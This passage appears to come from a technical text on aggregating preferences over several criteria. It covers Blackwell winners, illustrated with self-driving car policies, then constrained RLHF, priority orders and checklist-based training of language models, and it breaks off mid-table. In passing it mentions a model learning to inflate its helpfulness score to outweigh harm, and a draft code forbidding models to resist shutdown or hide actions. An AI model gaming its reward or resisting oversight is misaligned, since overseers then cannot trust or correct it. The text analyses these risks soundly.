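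The economist John Harsanyi used expected-utility theory to argue for measuring social welfare by adding up people's utilities (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). One version of the argument assumes that each person and society as a whole follow the theory, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The same mathematics applies if criteria such as comfort and speed replace people, so it could seem to rule out any other way of combining them.

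One reply is that a mixture may combine driving styles within one ride rather than pick one style for the whole ride. The car in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment redrew its policy at random every 18 time steps, so a run of 80 steps involved five draws. With a half-and-half mixture, 15 out of 16 runs would include both styles. A rider who prefers this mix to either style alone is no more irrational than someone who prefers coffee with milk to black coffee or milk alone.

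This reply is convincing, but if a mixed ride is a new experience, the averaging rule that Bhatia and colleagues use might not hold even on a single criterion. Switching between styles might be less comfortable than either style alone. The company would have to show people the mixture to find out.

Another reply is that expected-utility theory requires averaging utilities, but a utility need not be a weighted sum of scores. The company could define a ride's utility as the lower of its comfort and speed scores, then average over rides, as in the last column of the table above. This rule is non-linear, selects the moderate policy, and never ranks a lottery above its best outcome. The objection therefore applies to non-linear functions of average scores, but not to those of each ride's scores.

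Harsanyi's argument is also weaker for criteria than for people. In the previous section's example of additive independence, neither criterion favoured either car, but only one car ever gave a ride that was both rough and slow. Harsanyi's condition would require riders to be indifferent between the cars, but it seems reasonable to prefer the other one.

The argument is controversial even for people. Mongin and Pivato note that Amartya Sen disputed Harsanyi's claim to have given utilitarianism a new foundation, for technical reasons concerning the theory of utility. The theory's utilities are numbers that summarise a person's choices between gambles. They don't necessarily measure how well off the person is, so their sum may not measure total welfare.

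Another reply is that a lottery can be fair even when its outcomes are not. Suppose two equally qualified people apply for the last place on a training programme. If giving the place to either is equally good, expected-utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than choosing one of them. The economist Peter Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance. Sen also thought the axiom behind this implication need not apply to social decisions, but Harsanyi insisted that it does.

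Defenders of the theory can accommodate Diamond's case by treating "got the place in a fair draw" and "got the place through favouritism" as different outcomes. This makes the preference for a coin toss consistent, but if designers can redescribe outcomes whenever they like, the theory no longer rules anything out.

Fairness is a better reason to randomise between people than between driving styles, since a passenger on a rough ride gains little from knowing that the car might have been gentle. How much the objection matters for cars depends on how often people ride. A commuter who takes 40 rides a month with R will get about 20 of each kind, and can prefer that mix to 40 rides in A without being inconsistent. Someone taking a single ride to the airport, in a car that draws its driving style only once, has an even chance of getting either kind.

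## Setting acceptable levels on each criterion: target sets and the Blackwell winner

The company can set the lowest score it will accept on comfort and on speed instead of weighing one against the other. It might require a win share of at least 0.3 on each against every car on its list. The pairs of scores that meet both minimums make up the company's target set. On a graph with comfort on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical, this set is a square with opposite corners at (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 1).

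A target set can have other shapes, and Bhatia and colleagues draw two for comfort and speed. The first requires at least 0.4 on both. The second requires at least 0.3 on both and a total of at least 0.9, so a policy that scores 0.3 on comfort needs at least 0.6 on speed. A policy that scores 0.4 on both is acceptable under the first set but not the second.

The guarantees also require the target set to be convex, which means that if two combinations of scores are acceptable, so is every combination on the straight line between them. If a company would accept a very smooth, slow car or a very rough, fast one, but nothing in between, its target set is not convex.

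### The definition, term by term

Sometimes no mixture of the cars reaches the target set, and the designer then has to settle for the closest one. Let π be the company's mixture, π′ a rival mixture of the same cars, and S the target set. The Blackwell winner is the π that minimises

max over π′ of ρ(P(π, π′), S).

From the inside outwards:

- P(π, π′) is the list of π's win shares against π′, one for each criterion;
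- ρ is the distance from that list to the nearest point of S, and is zero if the list is already in S;
- the maximum finds the rival against which π misses the target by most;
- minimising over π then finds the mixture whose worst miss is smallest.

The designer also chooses how to measure distance to the target set. In their driving experiment, Bhatia and colleagues used the largest gap on any criterion, as do the examples below. When the target set consists of floors, this distance is the largest shortfall. A policy that scores 0.25 and 0.38 against floors of 0.3 and 0.4 is short by 0.05 and 0.02, so its distance is 0.05.

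The formula describes a game in which the company chooses a mixture and a critic then chooses the rival that makes that mixture look worst. The target set comes from *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956), which studied games whose payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

### Two cars and three sets of floors

Let p be the share of policy A in the mixture, with B making up the rest. The averaging rule gives these win shares:

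| | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture against A | 0.1 + 0.4p | 0.8 − 0.3p |
| Mixture against B | 0.5 + 0.4p | 0.5 − 0.3p |

The mixture gets its lowest comfort score against A and its lowest speed score against B. The company doesn't need to check rival mixtures, because a score against a mixture of A and B always lies between the scores against A and B.

With floors of 0.3, comfort requires 0.1 + 0.4p ≥ 0.3, so p must be at least 0.5. Speed requires 0.5 − 0.3p ≥ 0.3, so p can be at most 0.67. Any share in that range meets both floors, including the half-and-half mixture R.

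With floors of 0.4, comfort requires p to be at least 0.75 and speed requires it to be at most 0.33, so no mixture meets both floors. The shortfall is 0.3 − 0.4p on comfort and 0.3p − 0.1 on speed. Using more of A reduces the comfort shortfall and increases the speed shortfall, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 4/7.

| Floor on comfort | Floor on speed | Share of A | Largest shortfall |
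|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | anything from 0.50 to 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Lowering the floor on speed from 0.4 to 0.3 raises A's share from 0.57 to 0.71. With a weighted sum, the share would have stayed at 0 or 1, or jumped from one to the other.

When the floors are low, more than one mixture can meet them, and the definition provides no way to choose among those mixtures. If the company set both floors at zero, every policy would be a Blackwell winner, including one that was worse than another on every criterion. One way to break the tie is to raise the floors together until only one mixture meets them. In the example, this happens at about 0.33, where p is again 0.57.

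Floors let a company avoid setting an exchange rate between criteria only if some mixture meets them. If none does, the choice of distance reintroduces weights. Under the largest-shortfall distance, a shortfall of 0.07 on comfort is as bad as one of 0.07 on speed. If the company thought a shortfall on comfort was twice as bad, it would double that term, and with floors of 0.4 the best share of A would rise from 0.57 to 0.64.

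No policy can meet a floor above one half, because the possible rivals include the company's own mixture, and any mixture scores exactly 0.5 against itself on every criterion. A company that demands 0.6 on collision risk will always fall at least 0.1 short. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models and shows that equal floors of 0.5 or more on every criterion all select the same policy, the one whose lowest win share is highest. With these two cars, floors of 0.5 and floors of 0.9 both give p = 0.57, and the higher floors only increase the reported shortfall.

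### Older rules as special cases

With a single criterion and a minimum acceptable win rate of one half, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner. The von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against every rival, so its distance from the target is always zero. Any other mixture whose distance is always zero is also a von Neumann winner.

A weighted sum corresponds to a target set with one slanted edge. For any weights that add up to one, Bhatia and colleagues take the set of all scores whose weighted sum is at least one half. With equal weights on comfort and speed, the mixture's weighted sum against A is

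½ × (0.1 + 0.4p) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3p) = 0.45 + 0.05p.

This reaches one half only when p = 1, so the Blackwell winner is A, as it was under the weighted sum. If comfort has 3/7 of the weight, every p gives one half, so all the mixtures tie, also as before.

The edge of such a set is a straight line through the point (0.5, 0.5), and changing the weights only tilts the line. Floors give the set a corner, so they can single out a compromise that no choice of weights can.

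### Reaching a target on average

Blackwell studied what a player can achieve by playing the same game many times. Bhatia and colleagues show that repetition can make a big difference, using the two options from their proof about weights. Option 1 wins every comparison on the first criterion, option 2 wins every comparison on the second, and the designer wants at least one half on both.

Suppose the company uses option 1 with probability p. Its scores are

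- against option 1, p/2 on the first criterion and 1 − p/2 on the second;
- against option 2, ½ + p/2 on the first and ½ − p/2 on the second.

The first line meets both floors only if p = 1, and the second only if p = 0, so no single mixture meets them on both lines. The shortfall is (1 − p)/2 on the first line and p/2 on the second. The larger shortfall is smallest at p = ½, where both are 0.25, so the half-and-half mixture is the only Blackwell winner.

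The company could do better if it knew the rival before choosing, because it could copy the rival and score 0.5 on both criteria. With only one criterion, this knowledge wouldn't raise the score the company could guarantee, because by the minimax theorem that score doesn't depend on who chooses first. With several criteria, the theorem no longer holds and the order matters, as Zhang and colleagues stress. Here, choosing first instead of second lowers the company's guaranteed score from 0.5 to 0.25.

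In repeated play, the company can make up for choosing first. Suppose it keeps a running average of its scores on each criterion, and plays option 1 whenever the first average is below one half and option 2 whenever the second is. Option 1 earns either ½ or 1 on the first criterion, so a criterion that is behind never falls further behind. The two scores add up to one in every round, so when one average is above one half, the other is below it by the same amount. After T rounds, neither average can be more than 1/(2T) below one half, or 0.005 after 100 rounds, even if the rival knows the rule.

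A target set is approachable if a player can bring the average score as close to it as desired, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a convex set is approachable if and only if the player has an acceptable response to every mixture the opponent might use. Copying the opponent's mixture is one such response whenever the target set includes the point with 0.5 on every criterion. Floors of one half or less are therefore approachable however badly the criteria conflict. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, the remaining distance in general shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. That is slower than in this small example.

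Bhatia and colleagues don't use this result to choose a policy, because aggregating preferences is usually a one-time decision. The company publishes one mixture, and people may then compare it with anything on the list. Even for a fleet that could adjust its cars every day, the guarantee would apply only to the running average. A rider whose trip scored zero on comfort would not benefit from later trips that raised the average.

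### Finding the winner

Finding the Blackwell winner is a convex problem if the target set is convex. If one mixture misses the target by 0.1 and another by 0.2, an equal blend misses by at most 0.15. A search that keeps moving to better mixtures therefore can't get stuck at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

When the target set has flat sides and the distance is the largest gap, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. With floors, the programme looks for the mixture with the smallest shortfall t such that, for every rival and every criterion,

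win share of the mixture ≥ floor − t.

The two cars give four such inequalities, one for each cell of the score table above, and five cars judged on five criteria give 25. The shares must also add up to one, and neither the shares nor t can be negative.

Target sets with curved edges need a more general method. Bhatia and colleagues describe two: one uses only the distance from a given list of scores to the set, and the other uses the nearest point in the set but takes fewer steps. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that even one distance calculation may take a lot of computation for a complicated set, which is a reason to prefer sets with flat sides.

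### What the answers can guarantee

The company knows only the win shares in its survey, which differ from those in the whole population. Bhatia and colleagues treat the measured shares as the true ones and compute the winner from them. They prove that, with the largest-gap distance, the resulting mixture is at most 2e farther from the target than the best mixture, where e is the largest error in any win share.

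The factor of two is there because the survey may overstate how good the chosen mixture is by up to e and understate how good the best mixture is by up to e.

The number of answers the company needs to keep the extra distance below ε grows roughly in proportion to d²k/ε², where d is the number of options and k the number of criteria. If the distance is the sum of the shortfalls on all the criteria instead of the largest one, the bound on the number of answers is k² times as large, or 25 times for five criteria.

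The constants matter a lot at the size of a real survey. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, the probability that a win share based on N independent answers is off by more than x is at most 2*e*^(−2Nx²). With 50 answers, a single win share is within 0.19 of the truth with 95% confidence. But five cars and five criteria involve 50 win shares, and the guarantee depends on the worst of them. To be 95% confident about all 50 at once, the company has to allow an error of 0.28, and doubling this gives 0.55.

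If every floor is one half or lower, no policy can miss by more than 0.5, so this guarantee adds nothing. To guarantee an extra distance of at most 0.1, the company would need about 1,520 answers for each win share, or 76,000 in total.

The actual increase in shortfall is usually much smaller than the general bound. Suppose A's win share among 50 riders is 0.94 on comfort and 0.26 on speed, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.2. Each estimate is off by about one standard error. With floors of 0.4, the company would use A for 65% of rides instead of 57%, and its true shortfall would rise from 0.07 to 0.09. The general bound allows an increase of 0.12.

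Bhatia and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error. They construct two sets of win shares that differ for only one pair of options, and by so little that answers to random questions rarely reveal which set is true. A policy can meet a floor of one half on every criterion under the first set but not under the second. A method that can't distinguish the two sets must sometimes choose a poor policy. The resulting error grows with the number of options and criteria at the same rate as the upper bound, apart from a logarithmic factor.

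The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ in size. For six cars, five criteria and 50 answers per win share, the constants in the proof of the lower bound give an unavoidable error of only about 0.003. The true difficulty of a survey this size could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

Some problems need fewer answers than the worst case. Bhatia and colleagues analyse a larger version of rock-paper-scissors with one criterion, in which each option has a win share of 0.75 against half of the others and 0.25 against the rest. The von Neumann winner chooses every option with equal probability, so errors in the win shares tend to cancel, and the number of answers needed grows with d instead of d².

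All these results concern the distance to the target. The mixture itself can be much less stable. Suppose A's true win share is 0.52 on comfort and 0.48 on speed, and both floors are one half. The best mixture uses A half the time. If the survey estimates A's comfort share at 0.56, the company will use A three quarters of the time, which raises the shortfall by only 0.005. Riders may hardly notice because the cars are so similar, but a company shouldn't present the exact percentages as something the public chose.

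### Who chooses the target set

Three of the four conference reviewers of Bhatia and colleagues' paper had concerns about how the designer chooses the target set. One called the set "ad-hoc" and considered this the major concern. Another wrote that the paper didn't discuss how to choose the set, even though the whole method depends on it, and a third asked whether people could supply the set themselves. The driving study supports their concern, because people preferred the winner for one target set to the best single car but didn't prefer the winner for the other set to that car.

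One reviewer wanted a comparison with methods that look for Pareto-optimal solutions, but these methods still leave a choice among those solutions. In the running example, using more of A always raises the lowest comfort score and reduces the lowest speed score, so every mixture is Pareto-optimal on those scores. Choosing one mixture requires a target set, weights or a person looking at a list.

Bhatia and colleagues accept that their method leaves the choice of target set to the designer, and they list automating it as an open question. For any share of A, the designer can set floors that only a mixture with that share meets. For example, only a mixture with 90% of A meets floors of 0.46 on comfort and 0.23 on speed. A company that had already decided what to sell could therefore choose floors that justified it. Bhatia and colleagues ruled this out by fixing both of their target sets before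 collecting any answers, and a regulator could ask companies to do the same.

The list of cars also affects what a given floor means. Suppose the company adds a car that moves at walking pace, which everyone finds more comfortable but slower than A and B. On comfort, A and B score 0 against this slow car, and the slow car scores 0.5 against itself. To reach a floor of 0.3, the mixture would have to use the slow car at least 60% of the time, but its speed score against B could then be no higher than 0.2. The new Blackwell winner drops A and uses the slow car half the time and B the other half.

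A car that few people would want has displaced the one that most riders preferred. The company can avoid this by listing only cars it would be willing to use without the others, and by checking how much the winner changes when it removes a car from the list.

One way to give the public more influence over the target set is for the company to show people combinations of scores and ask which are acceptable. It wouldn't need to ask about every combination, because many of the answers follow from the two conditions on the set. If people accept 0.3 on comfort with 0.6 on speed, and also 0.6 on comfort with 0.3 on speed, convexity implies that 0.45 on both is acceptable. The other condition then implies that anything higher is acceptable too.

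Acceptable levels are hard to set because people don't naturally have opinions about win shares. A comfort score of 0.3, for example, means that three riders in ten find the policy more comfortable than its most comfortable rival. For collision risk in particular, the public and regulators are more likely to have a view about the number of crashes, which the company should test separately.

People may find it easier to point to an example. *Targeting in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Schwind, Everaere and colleagues) studies how to select the best options relative to one option, called the target, and sets out properties that any such method should have. A company could ask riders to name a car they consider just good enough and use its scores as the minimums. This gives a single point instead of a set, so the company would still have to find out which trade-offs around that point riders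 would accept.

A third method is to compute the winners for several target sets, let people try them, and keep the set whose winner they like best overall. People can make these judgements easily, and the method tests mixtures directly instead of relying on the averaging rule. However, the top score among several is likely to be partly due to luck, so the company should test its final choice on new people.

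None of these methods determines whose answers should count. If riders accept a less strict requirement on collision risk than cyclists do, the company has to aggregate their target sets, which raises the same problems as aggregating their votes.

### When randomising is acceptable

The mathematics of mixtures comes from games, where players randomise to be hard to predict. Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's finding that a player who always uses the same strategy is usually at a disadvantage. A passenger isn't trying to beat the car, so the company gains nothing by being hard to predict. It mixes to get more balanced average scores, and this benefit has to outweigh the drawbacks of leaving a ride to chance.

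Most importantly, every policy in the mixture should be acceptable by itself. A floor on the mixture's average score doesn't ensure this, because a good policy's score can offset a dangerous one's. One of the mixtures in Bhatia and colleagues' simulation gave a 15% share to a policy programmed to be attracted towards other cars and obstacles. If a policy is drawn five times per run, that one would control the car at some point in 56% of runs. This did no harm in a simulation, but for real roads the company should exclude such a policy before computing any mixture.

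Randomising is easier to defend when the people who bear the risk also benefit. A passenger who knows that some stretches of the trip will be quick and others smooth can decide whether to ride, but a cyclist beside the car hasn't agreed to anything and can't tell which policy is in control. The company could therefore mix policies that differ in comfort and speed, provided they are equally safe for people outside the car.

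The company should also check whether it needs a lottery. If passengers can choose between a gentle ride and a fast one, most will get what they want, while a lottery will often give the gentle ride to someone in a hurry. Letting passengers choose works less well when they share a car and disagree.

Even a company that wants a mixture's average scores may not need to choose between policies at random. With floors of 0.4, the winner uses A 4/7 of the time. The company could follow a published schedule that uses A for four stretches of every seven, or it could use A on winding roads and B on straight ones in about the same proportion. The averaging rule may not hold if the policy depends on the road, because the win shares come from whole trips. But passengers may well prefer a car that is gentle on bends and quick on straight roads to one that switches at random.

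When chance decides, the company should be able to reconstruct what happened. A passenger hurt during a rough stretch is entitled to ask why the car was driving that way. The company would need to show not only that the random draw selected B, but also that B was safe enough to use on that road and would have been even if it had controlled the whole trip.

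## Constraints, priority orders and worst-criterion rules in language model training

When several policies meet a company's floors, a constraint rule picks the one that scores highest on a chosen criterion. In the running example, any mixture that uses policy A for between 50% and 67% of rides scores at least 0.3 on both comfort and speed. A company that wants the quickest of these mixtures would use A for half its rides. Researchers have applied constraints to RLHF since 2023, usually to make a language model as helpful as possible while limiting the harm in its answers.

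### A weight that adjusts itself

Take the language model from the section on weighted sums. Its helpful answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, its cautious answer scores 0.3 and 0.9, and the original model gives each half the time. The developer now wants the most helpful model whose average harmlessness is at least 0.75. Training needs a single number to maximise, so the developer uses the Lagrangian:

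average helpfulness + μ × (average harmlessness − 0.75) − λ × (departure from the original model).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, again 0.05, and μ is the Lagrange multiplier. While μ stays fixed, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and μ on harmlessness. But the developer also changes μ during training:

new μ = old μ − step size × (average harmlessness − 0.75),

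or zero if the result would be negative. The weight on harmlessness therefore rises while the model is below the floor and falls while it is above. With a step size of 1, and a model retrained fully in each round, training goes like this:

| Round | Multiplier μ | Share of cautious answers | Average harmlessness | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
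| 3 | 0.90 | 23% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 93% | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 78% | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 74% | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The multiplier settles at about 1.09, where the model gives the cautious answer 75% of the time and just meets the floor. A fixed weight of 1.09 would have produced the same model, but the developer could not have known that number beforehand. The model would almost never give the cautious answer with a weight of 0.5, would give it half the time with a weight of 1, and would almost always give it with a weight of 2.

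Based on the final multiplier, raising the floor by 0.01 would reduce helpfulness minus the penalty by about 0.011. If no model can meet the floor, μ never converges. With a floor of 0.95, which neither answer reaches, μ would keep rising, pushing the model toward giving only cautious answers.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for language models. Paid workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then separately compared pairs of answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels to train a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The safety labels were needed to set the zero point because comparisons show only which of two answers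 is more harmful, not whether either is acceptable.

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable safety margin. The average can be below zero even when some answers are very harmful. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8.

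The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The share of answers to a set of test questions that the workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The constraint was probably not the only cause, because from the second round on the researchers also added questions that had provoked harmful answers from the model.

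A separate experiment compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on harmlessness, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. This is good evidence that the multiplier saves a developer from searching for a weight, but it doesn't rule out that some other fixed weight could do as well. In the example above, the right weight is also between 1 and 2, and using either 1 or 2 gives a very different model.

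Dai and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence that people find separate questions easier. Workers agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Researchers who checked a sample of the answers also approved more of them when the questions were separate. These gains are modest, and two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Workers may also have disagreed more about overall preferences because they weigh helpfulness and harm differently, rather than because the question was harder.

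A model can meet a constraint in training and still violate it in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. The cost model also makes mistakes. A version Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

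### When the multiplier doesn't settle

The multiplier in the example settled only because the steps were small enough. With a step size of 2, the share of cautious answers would keep swinging between about 50% and 97%, and the released model would depend on when the developer stopped training.

Training is even less stable in practice. Fully retraining a large model after every change in the multiplier is impractical, so developers usually alternate small updates to the model and the multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple game to show what can go wrong. One player chooses x to make the product xy large, and the other chooses y to make it small. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly adjust their numbers at the same time, each by a tenth of the other's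 number, they circle the balance point and end up 64% farther from it after 100 steps. Ordinary methods guarantee only that the average over all the steps approaches the best solution, but developers release the model from the last step.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to have each update anticipate the next one. The method first predicts where the model and the multiplier are heading, then uses these predictions to correct the actual update of each. They prove that the last model then converges to the best one that meets the constraints, under three conditions:

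- some model exceeds every floor by a margin;
- the rewards have an upper and a lower limit;
- the original model gives every possible answer some probability.

This result applies when training can set the probability of every answer directly, which isn't possible with a real neural network. For real networks, the paper proves only that the last model gets close to the best one. How close depends on the errors in estimating the rewards and on how well the network can represent the best policy.

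*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from people's comparisons without fitting a reward model. The proof covers interactions that may continue indefinitely, such as conversations with a user. The number of comparisons the algorithms need grows only polynomially as the required accuracy increases.

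These guarantees apply only to the model at the end of training, so a harmful earlier version might already have answered people. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training to meet the harmlessness constraints, including the slightly altered policies that the method tries out to collect feedback.

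### Priority orders

Under a constraint, harmlessness stops counting once the model has met the floor. A strict priority order maximizes harmlessness first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Under this order, the model in the example would always give the cautious answer, leaving aside the penalty for departing from the original model. Its average harmlessness would be 0.9 and its helpfulness 0.3, compared with 0.75 and 0.45 under the constraint.

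Developers use priority orders in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Microsoft AI published one such document, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, as a draft for consultation in September 2026. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code itself ranks first, the policies of businesses that deploy the model second, and users' preferences third. A model should fail at its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code. It must also never resist correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors.

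Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft was not yet training models on it. The draft's priority order mostly ranks sources of instructions, not scores on criteria, so Microsoft would still have to turn it into something it can measure during training.

The best argument for a priority order is that success on a lower criterion can never make up for violating a higher one. With a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a harm even if harmlessness has a very large weight, and a system that learns to inflate its helpfulness score may be able to reach that level. With a priority order, users also know in advance which consideration takes precedence.

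Under a strict priority order, tiny differences on the higher criterion can override huge ones on the lower. An answer that scores 0.91 on harmlessness and 0.1 on helpfulness beats one that scores 0.90 and 0.95. This matters more when the scores contain errors. If the cost model's 86% accuracy carried over to real use, it would misclassify about one answer in seven, and a developer who gave its classifications top priority would let those errors override every other criterion. Some of the errors would let harmful answers through, and others would block harmless ones.

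A strict priority order is also awkward to train on, because no single numerical score can represent it if harmlessness and helpfulness can each take any value in a range. Each level of harmlessness would need its own interval of numbers to hold the different levels of helpfulness, and these intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contained, but there are more possible levels of harmlessness than fractions. If the list of answers is finite, a weighted sum of the two scores does reproduce the order when the weight on harmlessness is large enough.

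An obvious compromise is to treat small differences as ties, but this can create a cycle. Suppose the developer ignores differences in harmlessness of 0.05 or less, and compares three answers:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer K | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Answer L | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Answer M | 0.72 | 0.7 |

L beats K because they tie on harmlessness and L is more helpful. M beats L for the same reason. But K beats M because their harmlessness scores differ by 0.08, which is too much to count as a tie. A fixed floor avoids this cycle, since each answer either meets it or doesn't. The word "meaningfully" in Microsoft's draft could describe either kind of rule, depending on whether the company judges each action against a fixed standard or against the alternatives.

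### Combining the items of a checklist

Developers now often grade language models with rubrics, or checklists, whose items differ by request. For example, someone might ask a model to suggest a vegan meat substitute without soy or gluten, in one detailed, funny sentence. The checklist would have an item for each requirement. A judge, usually another language model, assesses the answers against the checklist, and the developer has to combine the results for the items into a training signal.

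Suppose three answers get these scores:

| | Correct | Concise | Harmless | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Second answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Third answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

An equally weighted sum selects the first answer. A veto rejects any answer that fails a particular item, so rejecting answers that score below 0.3 on harmlessness and then applying equal weights selects the second. Some driving benchmarks get a similar effect by multiplying scores. Ranking answers by their lowest item score selects the third. The developer could also show the judge the whole checklist and ask for one score, but the judge might then favor any of the three, and nobody could see how it had weighed the items.

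An advantage of the lowest-item rule is that duplicate items don't affect it. If the checklist contained the harmlessness item twice, the first answer's average would fall to 0.55 and the second's to 0.58, so the second answer would then have the higher weighted sum, but each answer's lowest score would stay the same. However, the rule ignores how important each item is. If conciseness matters little, most people would probably prefer the second answer, which is much better on correctness, to the third.

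### The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner

Zhang and colleagues apply a worst-criterion rule to training. They start from the Blackwell winner for high, equal floors, which is the policy with the highest minimum win share across all criteria and rivals. For a language model, finding the hardest rival to beat would mean training a second large model against the first. A rival that could produce any output might also make every policy look equally bad.

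They therefore penalise the rival for departing from a reference model, which is the model before training. For one request, the value of a policy π is the minimum, over every checklist item k and every rival π′, of

(win share of π against π′ on item k) + λ × (departure of π′ from the reference model).

The rival is chosen to minimize this number, so it departs from the reference model only where doing so reduces the policy's win share by enough. Zhang and colleagues average the resulting value over all requests and call the policy with the highest average the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner.

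The players in this problem are the policy, the rival, and an opponent that sets the weights on the checklist items. Zhang and colleagues eliminate two of these three players.

The rival goes first. For any policy and any item, a formula gives the worst rival exactly. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by *e*^(−win share of the policy against that answer/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. The developer can therefore sample answers from the reference model and give more weight to those that beat the policy, without training a rival. The policy's value on the item becomes

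−λ × ln(average of *e*^(−win share/λ) over the reference model's answers).

Suppose the reference model has two equally likely answers and λ is 0.1:

| Item | Win share against answer 1 | Win share against answer 2 | Plain average | Value against the worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Tone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On accuracy, the worst rival gives answer 2 about 98% of the time, because that answer usually beats the policy. Accuracy is therefore the policy's worst item, even though the policy's plain average is higher on accuracy than on tone.

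The opponent who weights the items is easier to remove. A weighted mix of items never has a lower value than the worst item in it, so the developer only has to calculate each item's value and take the lowest. The worst item can differ from one request to the next.

The remaining player is the policy. If training could set the probability of every answer directly, the policy's problem would be concave, like the convex problems described earlier but with the sign of the objective reversed.

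### The PROSPER algorithm

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, PROSPER, repeats these steps:

1. Sample answers to each request from the current policy and from the reference model.
2. Have the judge compare them on every checklist item.
3. Find the item with the lowest value.
4. Score each answer by its win share on that item, giving more weight to the reference answers that beat the current policy.
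5. Adjust the policy so that better-scoring answers become more likely.

The last step is a regression that fits the network's probabilities as closely as possible to targets for many pairs of answers. For example, if two answers score 0.7 and 0.3 on the worst item and the step size is 1, the target is for the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's to grow by a factor of *e*^0.4, or about 1.5.

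An impossible item can therefore waste a request. If every answer fails the item, the judge should call every pair a tie, giving the item a value of about one half. If the policy does better than that on every other item, the impossible item is its worst. All the answers score the same on that item, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one policy produced during training comes close to the best possible value. The gap shrinks as training continues and the regression gets more accurate. Unlike Li and colleagues' result, theirs doesn't guarantee that the last policy is close to the best, so a developer would need to test several policies.

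### Cycles under joint and separate judging

The game-theoretic approach is worth using only if judges' preferences form cycles. Zhang and colleagues tested for cycles on 100 requests, with several answers to each generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The judge, another open model, Qwen3-14B, compared the answers once using the whole checklist and once for each item separately.

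Both kinds of judging often produced cycles when there were enough answers to compare. They also often left no Condorcet winner, which is more serious because a cycle among poor answers needn't affect the choice of the best. Judging items separately reduced both problems but eliminated neither. Zhang and colleagues link this to a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky, which traced people's intransitive preferences to the difficulty of combining several criteria into one judgement.

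The figures for separate judging are averages over items, so they may overstate the improvement for a whole checklist. If each of five items independently produced a cycle on 10% of requests, 41% of requests would have a cycle on at least one item.

### Results at 7 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in four ways. The baseline was reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), in which a judge scores each answer on each item and another language model supplies the weights for adding them up. They also tested two simplified versions of PROSPER, one in which the judge gave a single score for the whole checklist and one that replaced the worst rival with the reference model itself. They scored the results on two benchmarks of general requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, including versions that correct for style or length:

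| | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
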